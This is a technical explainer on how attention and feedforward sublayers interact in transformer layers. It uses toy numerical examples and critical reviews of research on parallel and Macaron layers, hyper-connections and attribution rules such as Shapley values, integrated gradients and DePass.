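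Attention can therefore affect m by changing the input to each expert, changing the weights of the experts' outputs, and replacing one expert with another. A replacement can make m jump. Suppose a layer runs only its higher-scoring expert, expert A scores u1 and always outputs (1, 0), and expert B scores 3u2 − 0.5 and always outputs (0, 1). For x = (2, 0), the scores are 2 and −0.5, so A runs. For x + a = (2, 1), they are 2 and 2.5, so B runs. The indirect effect of attention is (−1, 1). Because each expert's output is constant, every derivative is zero at both points, and a first-order estimate of the effect would be zero.

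Only part of the attention term a can directly influence which experts the router selects. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits the stream into two orthogonal components, one that affects the router's scores and one that the router's matrix maps to zero. Applying this split to a separates the part that can change which experts are selected from the part that can only change what the selected experts compute. Through normalisation, however, the second component still affects the scale of the state, which can alter the ranking of experts if the router has a bias, as in gpt-oss-20b.

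Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, give an example of context changing which experts are selected. Their small research model routes each token three times per layer, to four experts each time. They compared the token "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". In the first round, the two sets of experts overlapped by 14.3%, which corresponds to one shared expert out of seven distinct experts. The token's embedding is the same in both phrases, so the difference must come from attention, though possibly from attention in earlier layers. The example covers only one pair of phrases. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) claims more broadly that attention heads steer expert selection in Qwen 1.5-MoE, but its evidence is a correlation between heads and experts.

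Engineering work suggests that one layer's attention often leaves the router's top choice of expert unchanged. Systems that keep most experts outside the processor's fast memory save time by predicting which ones they will use. *MoE-CORE* (2026) does this by running the next layer's router on the current layer's routing state, before the model has added the current experts' output or the next attention output. *HOBBIT* (2024), which relies on the similarity between successive routing inputs, predicted the next layer's top expert with an average accuracy of 96%. This result is compatible with the "bank" example, because the earlier state already contains context from all previous attention sublayers. Experts ranked second to fourth may also change more often than the first.

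### Totals across layers

From the second layer onwards, x contains both attention and feedforward outputs from earlier layers. The state entering layer 2 is x_0 + a_1 + m_1, and m_1 already depends on a_1. Attention in layer 2 works on streams that contain feedforward outputs, so attention terms now depend on feedforward terms too. If a head copies a fact that a feedforward network wrote at an earlier position, the copy counts as part of an attention term, even though its content came from a feedforward network.

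A second toy layer shows what this does to the totals. It receives the state (3, 1), its attention sublayer copies the first coordinate into the second, and its feedforward network writes nothing. So a_2 is (0, 3) and the final state is (3, 4). A researcher could calculate each type's total by adding up its recorded outputs, or by removing every sublayer of that type and running the model again:

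| Type of sublayer | Sum of recorded outputs | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Feedforward | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Both rows added | (1, 4) | (2, 5) |

Without the feedforward networks, layer 2 would copy a 2 instead of a 3, and the final state would be (2, 3). Without attention, the first neuron would stay inactive and the state would remain (2, 0). The recorded outputs add up to the actual change from (2, 0) to (3, 4), while the removal effects add up to more than that. Both columns are correct, but they measure different things, so "attention contributed 60%" has no definite meaning until the writer specifies which measure it uses.

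Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this kind of dependence between layers. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how much each later layer's update changed relative to its original length. In a second version, they removed the earlier layer's contribution from the input of only one later layer, so the change did not spread. On ten school mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers still affected the prediction but depended little on one another.

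These figures are maxima over tokens and prompts, so a single token can produce a high value. The method also treats a + m as one unit, so it leaves out the step from a to m inside a layer. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used similar interventions, mainly on Qwen3, in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They found the largest disturbances when they removed middle-layer components that their measure had linked to combining information.

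### Expanding the network into paths

If every sublayer were linear, it would be possible to separate these dependencies exactly. Let the attention sublayer multiply its input by a matrix A and the feedforward sublayer by a matrix B. The layer's output is then

x + xA + (x + xA)B = x + xA + xB + xAB

Each term is a path through the layer that passes through neither sublayer, only attention, only the feedforward network, or both. Each further sublayer doubles the number of paths, so the 24 sublayers of GPT-2 Small would give 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

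Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced the path view of residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a study of image classifiers. They pointed out that deleting one of n blocks leaves half of the 2ⁿ paths intact. In a 110-layer network, deleting most single blocks had no noticeable effect on performance, whereas deleting any layer of a network without residual connections reduced performance to chance. They concluded that the paths don't depend strongly on one another.

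That experiment is good evidence of redundancy in those classifiers, but it doesn't make the output a sum over paths. Veit and colleagues' equations keep the nested form, in which each block receives the sum of everything before it. For a transformer layer, a sum over paths would be x + a + F(x) + F(a). In the toy layer this gives (2, 1) instead of (3, 1). The missing vector is all of m, because F(x) and F(a) are both zero.

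One response is to replace each non-linear function with a Taylor series. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every block's output by a small factor λ and sort the result by powers of λ. For a single transformer layer, with other positions held fixed, their expansion is

x + λ[a + F(x)] + λ²J·a + terms in λ³ and above

The path through both sublayers appears as J·a, the first-order estimate from above with J taken at x, rather than as F(a), which composing the two sublayers would give. The higher-order terms involve further derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe them as much harder to interpret. In an ordinary transformer λ is 1, so these terms aren't guaranteed to be small. For a deep network, the expansion also evaluates every block at the starting embedding, which may be very different from the state a late layer receives.

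Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, use several starting points instead of one. They give the example of attention followed by a feedforward network and note that F(x + a) can't be separated directly into a contribution from x and one from a. Their method approximates it with a weighted average of two Taylor expansions, one around x and the other around a, and collects the error in a remainder. The simplest version is

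F(x + a) = w_1 F(x) + w_2 F(a) + remainder, where w_1 + w_2 = 1

In the toy layer, both F(x) and F(a) are zero, so the remainder is the whole of m whatever the weights. Adding first derivatives changes nothing, because the neuron is inactive around both points. (The method assumes smooth functions, but a smooth curve close to ReLU would give almost the same result.)

Chen and colleagues say that the remainder generally doesn't disappear as the order of the expansion grows, and they present their expansions as rewriting a network's computation, not approximating it. On real language models, they found that the logits from an expansion could have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own, so the paths can be useful in practice. But the user chooses the weights and the expansion points, and a different choice changes how much of the output is attributed to each path and to the remainder.

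### Cutting the connection

The most direct measure of how much a layer's feedforward term depends on its attention would be the length of F(x + a) − F(x) divided by the length of m. This ratio is 1 in the toy layer. In *First Attentions Last*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2025) took real models and gave every feedforward network x instead of x + a, while still adding a to the stream, then measured the effect on prediction. This change removes attention's indirect effect within each layer but keeps its direct effect. For comparison, they also removed attention altogether.

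The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss (lower is better). The last column converts these figures back to losses and shows how much of the loss increase from removing attention occurs when only the connection is cut.

| Model | Original | Connection cut | Attention removed | Share of loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.39 | 892 | 5,340 | 73% |
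| CodeLlama 34B | 1.80 | 37.1 | 1,485 | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 25.1 | 505 | 3,996 | 59% |

Cutting only the connection from a layer's attention output to its feedforward network raises loss by around half to three quarters as much as removing attention, so these feedforward networks clearly rely on that output. Kim and colleagues emphasise how much more performance remains after this cut than after removing attention, and the difference looks large in perplexity.

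Kim and colleagues cut the connection in all layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly any particular layer relies on it. Each layer also received a state that the earlier cuts had altered, and small errors could build up. Removing attention from one layer at a time usually did much less harm. In CodeLlama, removing the first attention sublayer raised perplexity from 1.80 to 4.56, but removing a later one raised it to only 1.81 on average. That small change includes both the direct and indirect effects of the removed sublayer.

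Kim and colleagues also found that neighbouring feedforward networks receive very similar inputs. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity between these inputs was 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.60 between neighbouring attention outputs. The researchers took this as a sign that a feedforward network may not need the latest attention output. The perplexities show that this inference has limits, because a small difference in the input can still cause a large difference in the output.

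Training can remove most of this dependence. Kim and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch with the connection present only in the first layer, and it reached a perplexity of 17.98, compared with 17.75 for the standard design. So the damage was much greater in the finished models because their weights had been trained to use the connection. A model that never has the connection can learn to rely on attention outputs from earlier layers instead, which is why parallel layers work.

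## What changes when the sublayers are reordered or run in parallel

A parallel layer gives the feedforward network the same input as attention, then adds both outputs to the stream together:

x″ = x + a + F(x)

GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and Google's PaLM run the two sublayers in parallel. The layer update is still a + m, but m is F(x) instead of F(x + a). The shortened equation on Northeastern's course page is correct for this design, though it is wrong for a standard layer.

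With parallel sublayers, F in the toy layer would receive (2, 0), the neuron would stay inactive, and the new state would be (2, 1) instead of (3, 1). The whole update would come from attention. In any single parallel layer, removing attention changes the output by exactly a, and removing the feedforward network changes it by F(x). These two effects add up to the update because the feedforward network's input no longer includes a.

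The attention and feedforward sublayers can still interact one layer later. Suppose a second parallel layer has the same neuron and its attention sublayer writes nothing. The neuron receives (2, 1), its activation is 0.5, and it writes (1, 0), so the final state is (3, 1) after all. The second layer's feedforward term depends entirely on the first layer's attention term. In a parallel model, only the last attention sublayer has no feedforward network after it, so its output has only a direct effect on the prediction.

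The parallel design also reduces the number of paths through the model. If all sublayers were linear, a standard layer would have four paths and a parallel layer three, because no path could go through both sublayers of a parallel layer. Twelve parallel layers would have 3¹², or 531,441, paths, compared with 4¹², or about 16.8 million, for the twelve standard layers of GPT-2 Small.

### Why developers run the sublayers in parallel

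Developers run the sublayers in parallel mainly for speed. They spread a large model's weights over many chips, and each chip computes only part of a sublayer's output. An operation called an all-reduce adds up the parts and sends the total to every chip. A standard layer needs one all-reduce after attention, because the feedforward network can't start without x + a, and another after the feedforward network. In a parallel layer, each chip can add its parts of a and F(x) first, so one all-reduce is enough.

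Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that running the attention and feedforward sublayers in parallel raised training throughput by 15% in Mesh Transformer JAX, an earlier code base. The loss curves were similar to those of the standard design early in training, but this doesn't show how the finished models would have compared.

*Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes further advantages of running the sublayers in parallel. The layer needs only one normalisation, and the code can join matrices from the two sublayers into larger ones, which chips multiply more efficiently. For example, it can stack the attention output matrix on top of the feedforward output matrix. A single multiplication then produces a + m without computing either term separately, so a researcher who wants to record both terms has to split the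 matrix again.

Pope and colleagues also built a version of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM with standard layers. On 64 chips with a batch of 512 sequences, it took 14% longer per generation step than the original. The difference was smaller when the model processed a prompt, because the layout used for that stage sends less data between chips.

The speedup from running the sublayers in parallel depends on the hardware and the code. He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, cite a 15% increase in training speed for PaLM but measured only 5% in their own BERT-style model, which they trained on a single consumer graphics card. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, their parallel model scored 78.5 and their standard model 78.9, a difference within the variation between training runs. He and Hofmann also note that, according to PaLM's developers, parallel layers compare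 better with standard ones as models grow.

GPT-J normalises x once for both sublayers. GPT-NeoX-20B uses two normalisations with separate learned factors because of a coding oversight, which Black and colleagues noticed too late to restart training. In their later small-scale experiments, the choice between one and two normalisations made no difference to performance.

### Parallel versions of BERT and RoBERTa

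Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, tried to explain why models can work without passing a layer's attention output to its feedforward network. They proposed that the network's main job is to keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming alike, and that attention's output, a, is short compared with its input, x. If both are true, spreading out the x vectors should work about as well as spreading out the x + a vectors.

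They made parallel versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, a related model trained on more data. Both have 24 post-norm layers, so each parallel layer computes Norm(x + a + F(x)). The table gives scores on six GLUE tasks.

| Model | Standard layers | Parallel layers |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, average | 92.8 | 92.2 |
| BERT-large, average | 89.6 | 89.5 |
| BERT-large, best task for parallel layers (MRPC) | 85.0 | 86.8 |
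| BERT-large, worst task for parallel layers (MNLI) | 86.6 | 85.5 |

The averages are close, but the parallel models didn't learn from scratch. Sonkar and Baraniuk initialised them with the weights of the standard models and then trained each for 72 hours on four graphics cards. The results therefore show that a trained model can adapt to losing the connection. They can't show that it would have learned equally well without the connection from the start. (The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch is better evidence on that point.)

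The extra training of the parallel RoBERTa also used less data, 20 GB of text compared with 160 GB for the original model. Sonkar and Baraniuk attribute the larger gap for RoBERTa to this difference. But the parallel model inherited weights trained on all 160 GB, so it had not necessarily seen less text overall. The gap could come from the parallel design, the narrower data or stopping the extra training too early.

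To test their first assumption, the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between token vectors at each layer. Without feedforward networks, the similarity approached 1 within a few layers, so all the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The parallel design prevented this about as well as the standard one. Feedforward networks therefore keep tokens distinct in both designs, but this could be a side effect of a network that mainly retrieves facts.

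For the second assumption, they compared lengths in RoBERTa-large and found that attention's output was much shorter than its input at every layer. But the length of attention's output is a poor guide to its effect on the feedforward network. If the toy layer had x = (2.45, 0) and a = (0, 0.1), the attention term would be only 4% as long as the state, yet the neuron would still output nothing without it. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in real models, since cutting the connection without retraining severely damaged them. Retraining probably explains more of the parallel models' success than the shortness of a does.

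### The layer as a numerical solver

Lu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View*, offer a mathematical reason to care about the order of the sublayers. They treat each token's vector as the position of a particle that moves as it passes through the model. A differential equation gives its velocity:

dx_i/dt = P(x_i, x_1, …, x_n) + Q(x_i)

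P depends on all the particles, as attention depends on all the tokens, while Q depends on one particle only, like a feedforward network.

Computers usually solve such equations approximately, in time steps of some length γ. Euler's method multiplies the current velocity by γ and adds the result to the position. Applying it to both terms at once gives

x_i(t + γ) = x_i + γP(x_i, x_1, …, x_n) + γQ(x_i)

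If γP is the attention sublayer and γQ the feedforward sublayer, this is a parallel layer, as Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers*, point out. Lie–Trotter splitting takes the two terms in turn:

x̃_i = x_i + γP(x_i, x_1, …, x_n)

x_i(t + γ) = x̃_i + γQ(x̃_i)

This is the standard layer, in which the second step starts from where the first one ended.

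Lu and colleagues then use a known theorem about a solver's local error, its distance from the true solution after one step. For Lie–Trotter splitting the error is of order γ², so halving the step divides it by about four. A more accurate scheme, Strang–Marchuk splitting, has an error of order γ³, which falls by a factor of about eight. It puts half a step of Q on either side of P. In a transformer, this becomes

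x̃ = x + ½F₁(x)

x̂ = x̃ + Attn(x̃)

x″ = x̂ + ½F₂(x̂)

The result, called Macaron Net after the sandwich-shaped biscuit, has the layer update ½m₁ + a + ½m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the outputs of F₁ and F₂. Attention depends on m₁, and m₂ depends on both m₁ and a, so each type of sublayer influences the other within one layer. If both networks contain the toy neuron and attention still outputs (0, 1), F₁ outputs (0, 0), F₂ outputs (1, 0), which is then halved, and the new state is (2.5, 1).

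Lu and colleagues halved the width of each feedforward network to keep the number of parameters the same. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

| Test | Standard layers | Macaron layers |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, small model | 34.4 | 35.4 |
| English to German, base model | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| English to German, big model | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| GLUE, BERT-base | 77.4 | 79.7 |

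Some of these gains come from weak baselines. For the big translation model, Lu and colleagues adopted a larger batch size and learning rate from earlier work, which had already reached 29.3 with standard layers. Against that result, the gain is 0.9 points instead of 1.8. On GLUE, the published BERT-base scored 78.3, higher than their reproduction, though it was trained on slightly different data. Macaron Net still scores higher in both comparisons.

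### Does the solver analogy hold?

The theorem about error orders doesn't apply to either architecture. The proof assumes that each substep solves its own part of the equation exactly, whereas a transformer sublayer takes a single Euler step, which has an error of order γ² by itself. Expanding the Macaron equations for fixed P and Q leaves an error of

γ²(½P′P + ¼Q′Q) + terms in γ³ and above

where P′ and Q′ are matrices of derivatives. The advantage in order is therefore gone.

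A one-dimensional example confirms this. Let P(x) = Q(x) = x and start at 1, so that the true solution after one step is e^(2γ). The errors are:

| Layer type | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.0214 | 0.0052 |
| Standard | 0.0114 | 0.0027 |
| Macaron | 0.0087 | 0.0020 |

Halving the step divides all three errors by a little over four. The Macaron layer is the most accurate here, but only by a constant factor that depends on P and Q.

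Error orders also describe what happens as steps become small, and a trained transformer's steps aren't small. A standard layer and a parallel layer with the same weights differ by F(x + a) − F(x), which is of order γ², so switching from one to the other should hardly matter when steps are small. But when Kim and colleagues made this switch by cutting the connection in every layer, the models' predictions became far worse.

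Another difficulty is that each layer has its own weights, so P and Q must change with time. Lu and colleagues allow for this by treating time as an extra variable, but the error estimates then hold only if P and Q change smoothly, and nothing in ordinary training makes neighbouring layers' weights similar. Training also doesn't supply a true solution to approximate. It optimizes predictions, and a layer that follows some differential equation more closely doesn't necessarily predict better.

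A simpler explanation for Macaron Net's results is that it has one more non-linear step per layer than a standard transformer, for the same number of parameters. When its layers are stacked, the second feedforward network of one layer comes just before the first network of the next. Apart from the two ends of the model, the sequence is therefore attention followed by two half-width feedforward networks. Lu and colleagues themselves conclude from the GLUE results that stacking more feedforward sublayers can help. Training a model with attention first and both half-width networks after it would test whether placing attention between them matters.

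The more accurate scheme didn't consistently do better in Zhong and colleagues' experiments either. Their parallel layers, which correspond to the crudest solver of the three, raised the accuracy of a small image classifier from 66.0% to 70.9%. On language, the results depended on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Without dropout, the parallel model had the lower perplexity (60.2 against 65.1), but at a dropout rate of 0.1 the standard model did better (72.7 against 76.2). Replacing Euler's method with a fourth-order solver raised the image classifier's accuracy to 72.7%, but it runs the sublayers four times per step, so the gain may come from the extra computation.

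### Several streams

The designs so far change what each sublayer receives but keep a single stream. Hyper-connections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, introduced, replace it with n parallel streams, usually four. Every stream starts as a copy of the embedding. Write X for the matrix with one stream per row. Each attention or feedforward sublayer then does the following:

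t = Sublayer(pX)

X_new = HX + qᵀt

The row vector p contains the weights for combining the streams into one input, H mixes the old streams, and q determines how strongly the sublayer's output t contributes to each stream. The model learns these weights and, in the dynamic version, also adjusts them for each token. At the end, the model adds the streams together.

Suppose two streams both hold x = (2, 0) and attention writes a = (0, 1) to the first one only. If the feedforward network reads the first stream, it receives x + a, as in a standard layer. If it reads the second, it receives x, as in a parallel layer. If it reads a sum of the two streams with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it receives x + 0.75a = (2, 0.75), and the toy neuron writes (0.5, 0). Training can therefore set the feedforward input anywhere between the standard and parallel cases.

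The final state is still an exact sum of the sublayers' outputs, but with learned coefficients:

final state = c_0 x_0 + Σ over layers l of (c_a,l a_l + c_m,l m_l)

Each coefficient depends on the write weights q and on every later mixing matrix H. A researcher can record them all in one run. But in the dynamic version, changing an attention output also changes later coefficients, which gives attention another indirect effect on the result.

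Zhu and colleagues examined these weights in a 16-layer, one-billion-parameter model with four streams. In the sixth layer, the attention output hardly contributed to the feedforward network's input, so the model had learned something close to a parallel layer. In the first half of the model, most attention outputs contributed mainly to the next feedforward network and very little to later sublayers. The embedding contributed almost nothing to the final state, whereas a standard transformer carries it to the end with a weight of one.

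In a seven-billion-parameter model, hyper-connections lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559 and raised average accuracy on downstream tasks from 70.1% to 71.0%. One stream with learned weights did slightly worse than an ordinary residual connection, so the benefit requires more than one stream.

### Constrained mixing

Repeated mixing can make the coefficients very large. *mHC* traces training instability in a 27-billion-parameter model to this growth. The product of the mixing matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times. *mHC* applies the constraint described earlier for *DeepSeek-V4*, which makes every row and column of H sum to one. This reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6 times, and training with four streams took 6.7% longer than with one.

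With this constraint, only the sublayers' outputs change the total of the streams:

total_new = total + (q_1 + … + q_n) t

Later layers can't change the coefficient of t. *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) proves an equivalent result, that the mean of the streams follows an ordinary residual network's update rule. Each sublayer's input is still a weighted combination of the streams, so differences between the streams affect what it computes.

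In practice the columns sum to one only approximately, because the algorithm in *mHC* alternately rescales columns and rows and stops after 20 rounds with a row step. The factor of 1.6 is the remaining column error over the whole depth of the model, so an early output could count for noticeably more or less in the final total than its write weights imply. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) gives a construction that satisfies both constraints exactly. *oHC* (2026) instead uses rotations of the four streams, which preserve the streams' combined length but not generally their total. Later mixing can therefore shrink a term's contribution to the total or even reverse its sign.

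It is unclear how much the mixing contributes to performance. In *mHC*, adding learned mixing to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.022, adding learned input weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned write weights brought it to 0.027. Adding mixing produced the largest drop, but it was added first, so its 0.022 includes any benefit that the other weights could also have provided without it.

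Later work suggests that they can provide much of it. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites reports that removing the mixing largely preserves quality, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) describes the mixing in trained models as near-identity. *GHC* (2026) defines a version in which H is exactly the identity. Each stream is then a running sum to which attention adds q_a a and the feedforward network adds q_m m. Each stream has its own weights q_a and q_m.

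*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) adapts ablation and related methods to the individual streams of multi-stream models. But each stream contains outputs from both attention and feedforward sublayers, so removing a stream doesn't measure the contribution of either type.

### Learned weights on earlier outputs

Other designs connect each layer directly to the outputs of earlier ones. In Xiao, Meng and colleagues' *MUDDFormer* (2025), the weights of these connections vary with the input. A 2.8-billion-parameter MUDDFormer matched the training perplexity of Pythia-6.9B, a standard model more than twice its size. The connections added only 0.4% to its computation.

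Attention Residuals, whose formula appeared earlier, go further and drop the running sum. In the full version that *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes, the number of weights grows by one with each sublayer. A 12-layer model has 24 sublayers, so the count goes from one weight at the first to 24 at the last, for a total of 300 per token.

The feedforward network in a layer may give that layer's attention output a large weight, which makes the layer nearly standard, or a weight near zero, which makes it nearly parallel. *Depth Memory* computes the weights by comparing a learned query with a normalised copy of each earlier output. Normalising keeps an output's length from affecting its weight, but the weighted sum still uses each output at its full length.

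The layer update also loses its usual meaning. In a pre-norm model, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) notes, a sublayer's output equals the change in the state. When a sublayer's input is instead a weighted sum of earlier outputs, subtracting successive states no longer recovers a sublayer's output. If the embedding is (2, 0), the first attention output is (0, 1), and the next sublayer gives each a weight of one half, its input is (1, 0.5). The change from the previous input is (−1, 0.5), which differs from the attention output.

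The four-layer blocks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* keep part of the original sum because each layer's attention and feedforward outputs go into the same block total. Later sublayers can change the weight on that total, but they can't weight a layer's attention output differently from its feedforward output.

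## Rules for sharing the feedforward output among its inputs

The incoming state x and the attention term a interact inside the feedforward network, so dividing its output m between them requires an attribution rule. Researchers use several rules, which divide m differently even for the toy layer.

In that layer, x = (2, 0) supplies 2 to the neuron's sum, a = (0, 1) supplies 1, and the bias supplies −2.5. The activation is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the write direction (2, 0) gives m = (1, 0). A neuron always writes along the same direction, so dividing m among the inputs means dividing one number, here 1.

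### Dividing one neuron's output

Removal credits each input with the amount m falls when that input is removed. The toy neuron needs both inputs, so each gets a credit of 1. Each credit correctly describes the effect of removing one input alone, but the two add up to 2, so they aren't shares of m.

Shapley values do add up. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, credits each with the change that follows its arrival, and averages the credits over every possible order. If x arrives first, nothing happens until a arrives, so a gets 1. If a arrives first, x gets 1. The average is 0.5 each. With I for the interaction term defined earlier, the general formulas for two inputs are

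credit to x = F(x) − F(0) + ½I

credit to a = F(a) − F(0) + ½I

The rule therefore divides the interaction equally. Applying it exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because n inputs require the network's output for all 2ⁿ subsets.

The integrated gradients method increases all the inputs together, from a baseline that stands for their absence to their actual values. At each small step, every input gets credit for its part of the change in the output. With a baseline of zero, the neuron's sum at a fraction α of the way is 3α − 2.5, so the neuron is active only for the last sixth of the path, where each unit of input adds 2 to the output. The credit to x is 2 × 2 × 1/6 = 2/3, and to a it is 1 × 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

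For an ungated neuron and a zero baseline, the integral has a simple solution. If s and t are the amounts that x and a supply to the neuron's sum, and b is the bias, the part of the activation credited to x is

[g(s + t + b) − g(b)] × s / (s + t)

Integrated gradients therefore divide each neuron's output in proportion to s and t. A different baseline gives a different division. If the baseline is x alone, for example, a gets all of m.

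Another rule freezes the neuron's gate. A ReLU neuron in effect multiplies its sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. If we record this multiplier and treat it as a constant, the neuron becomes linear, and its output splits into

2 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × (−2.5) = 4 + 2 − 5

So x gets 4, a gets 2 and the bias gets −5. *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) used this approach to trace neurons' outputs back to earlier terms in the stream. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extended it to smooth activation functions. For example, Swish multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), a number between 0 and 1, and Golden holds sigmoid(z) fixed.

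*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also keeps each neuron's activation fixed but splits it among the inputs using a softmax over the amounts they supply. In the toy layer, x supplies 2 and a supplies 1, so x's share is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 and a's is 0.27.

| Rule | Credit to x | Credit to a | Do the credits add up to m? | Needs a baseline? | Treatment of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
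| Removal | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Always present, no credit |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Always present, no credit |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes | Always present, no credit |
| Frozen gate | 4 | 2 | Yes, with −5 for the bias | No | Gets its own credit |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | Yes | No | No credit |

The "yes" for Shapley values and integrated gradients assumes that the feedforward network outputs zero at the baseline. If its output there is not zero, that part of m is not divided among the inputs.

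### Biases, grouping and the choice of a rule

The large difference between integrated gradients and the frozen gate comes entirely from how the bias is treated. If the bias also starts at zero and grows along the path, the neuron's sum is 0.5α, which is positive whenever α is above zero. The credits are then 4, 2 and −5, the same as with the frozen gate. Treating the bias as a third input also changes the Shapley values, to 2.33 for x, 1.33 for a and −2.67 for the bias. So before choosing a rule, a researcher has to decide whether a neuron's bias is a cause of its output or part of the background.

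Under some rules, the credit to a also depends on whether x is treated as one input or split into the embedding and earlier sublayer outputs that sum to it. Suppose x consists of two equal terms, (1, 0) and (1, 0). The neuron becomes active only when all three inputs are present, so Shapley values give each input one third of the credit, and the credit to a falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The softmax rule also gives each input one third, which raises the credit to a from 0.27 to 0.33. Integrated gradients and the frozen gate give a the same credit as before.

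The softmax rule also assigns part of a neuron's output to components that supply nothing to the neuron. If we add the zero vector as a third component, its score is 0, and its share is e⁰ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 9%.

Measurements on the neuron can't settle which rule is right. Its output is 0 for no input, 0 for x alone, 0 for a alone and 1 for both, and every rule in the table is compatible with these four values. The rules apply different standards of fairness. Shapley values give equal credit to inputs that are equally necessary, while integrated gradients give more credit to the input that supplies more. A measurement can show that a rule is useful for some purpose, such as finding the words that a prediction depends on, but another rule may be better for a different purpose.

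### DePass

Hong and colleagues built DePass to follow such credits through a whole model. Its name is short for "decomposed forward pass". It runs the model normally, keeps the attention weights and neuron activations, and then makes a second pass in which every state consists of labelled components:

1. The method splits the state at each position into components that add up to it. To trace input tokens, it uses one label per token and puts each token's embedding under that token's label.
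2. At each normalisation, it divides every component by the scale recorded for the full state.
3. In the attention sublayer, it sends each component through the value and output matrices with the recorded attention weights, and adds the result to the component with the same label.
4. In the feedforward sublayer, it takes the dot product of each neuron's read direction with every component, turns these numbers into shares with a softmax, and divides the neuron's output accordingly.
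5. After the last layer, it multiplies each component by the unembedding column of the predicted token, which gives each label's contribution to the logit.

The components add up to the real state at every stage, because attention is linear once its weights are fixed, and because the softmax shares add up to one. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" is 17.12, of which "capital" contributes 8.94 and "France" 5.06. The logit of "known" is 12.62, of which "France" contributes only 1.80.

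The labels can also stand for attention heads, neurons or chosen directions in the stream. To divide a layer's feedforward output between x and a, a researcher can start with one label for the incoming state and one for each head.

Grouping tokens can change a word's total score, as the paper's examples show. In a prompt about Catalonia, the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately, for a total of 7.43. When Hong and colleagues gave both tokens one label from the start, the word scored 6.38, and the difference went to the other words. With a frozen gate, the total would have been the same whether or not the tokens were grouped.

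They justify the softmax by its results and acknowledge its "heuristic origin". In one comparison, they used three versions of the method to rank the tokens in factual prompts, then masked tokens in Llama 2 7B according to each ranking. The table shows the average relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Rule for dividing a neuron's output | Top 10% of tokens masked (higher is better) | Only top 50% of tokens kept (lower is better) |
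|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Subtract the lowest score, then rescale | 64.8% | 87.7% |
| Linear division | 59.4% | 92.3% |

The softmax rule clearly finds important tokens better here. But the test uses only the order of the scores, and it again measures importance by the effect of removing tokens, so it can't show that 0.73 is a truer share than 0.67 for the toy neuron.

Another experiment used DePass to deal with misinformation in prompts that contained a false statement followed by a question. A linear classifier had learned to recognise states associated with untruthful text. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens whose states look untruthful. DePass finds the input tokens that contributed most to those states and masks the same number of tokens as TACS. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

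| Model and test | No added statement | False statement | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, CounterFact | 72.2 | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and the two exceptions are the Qwen2 results in the table. This is good evidence for tracing a state back to its sources instead of judging each token by its own state. The experiment didn't compare the softmax rule with other ways of dividing a neuron's output, so it provides little evidence about that rule.

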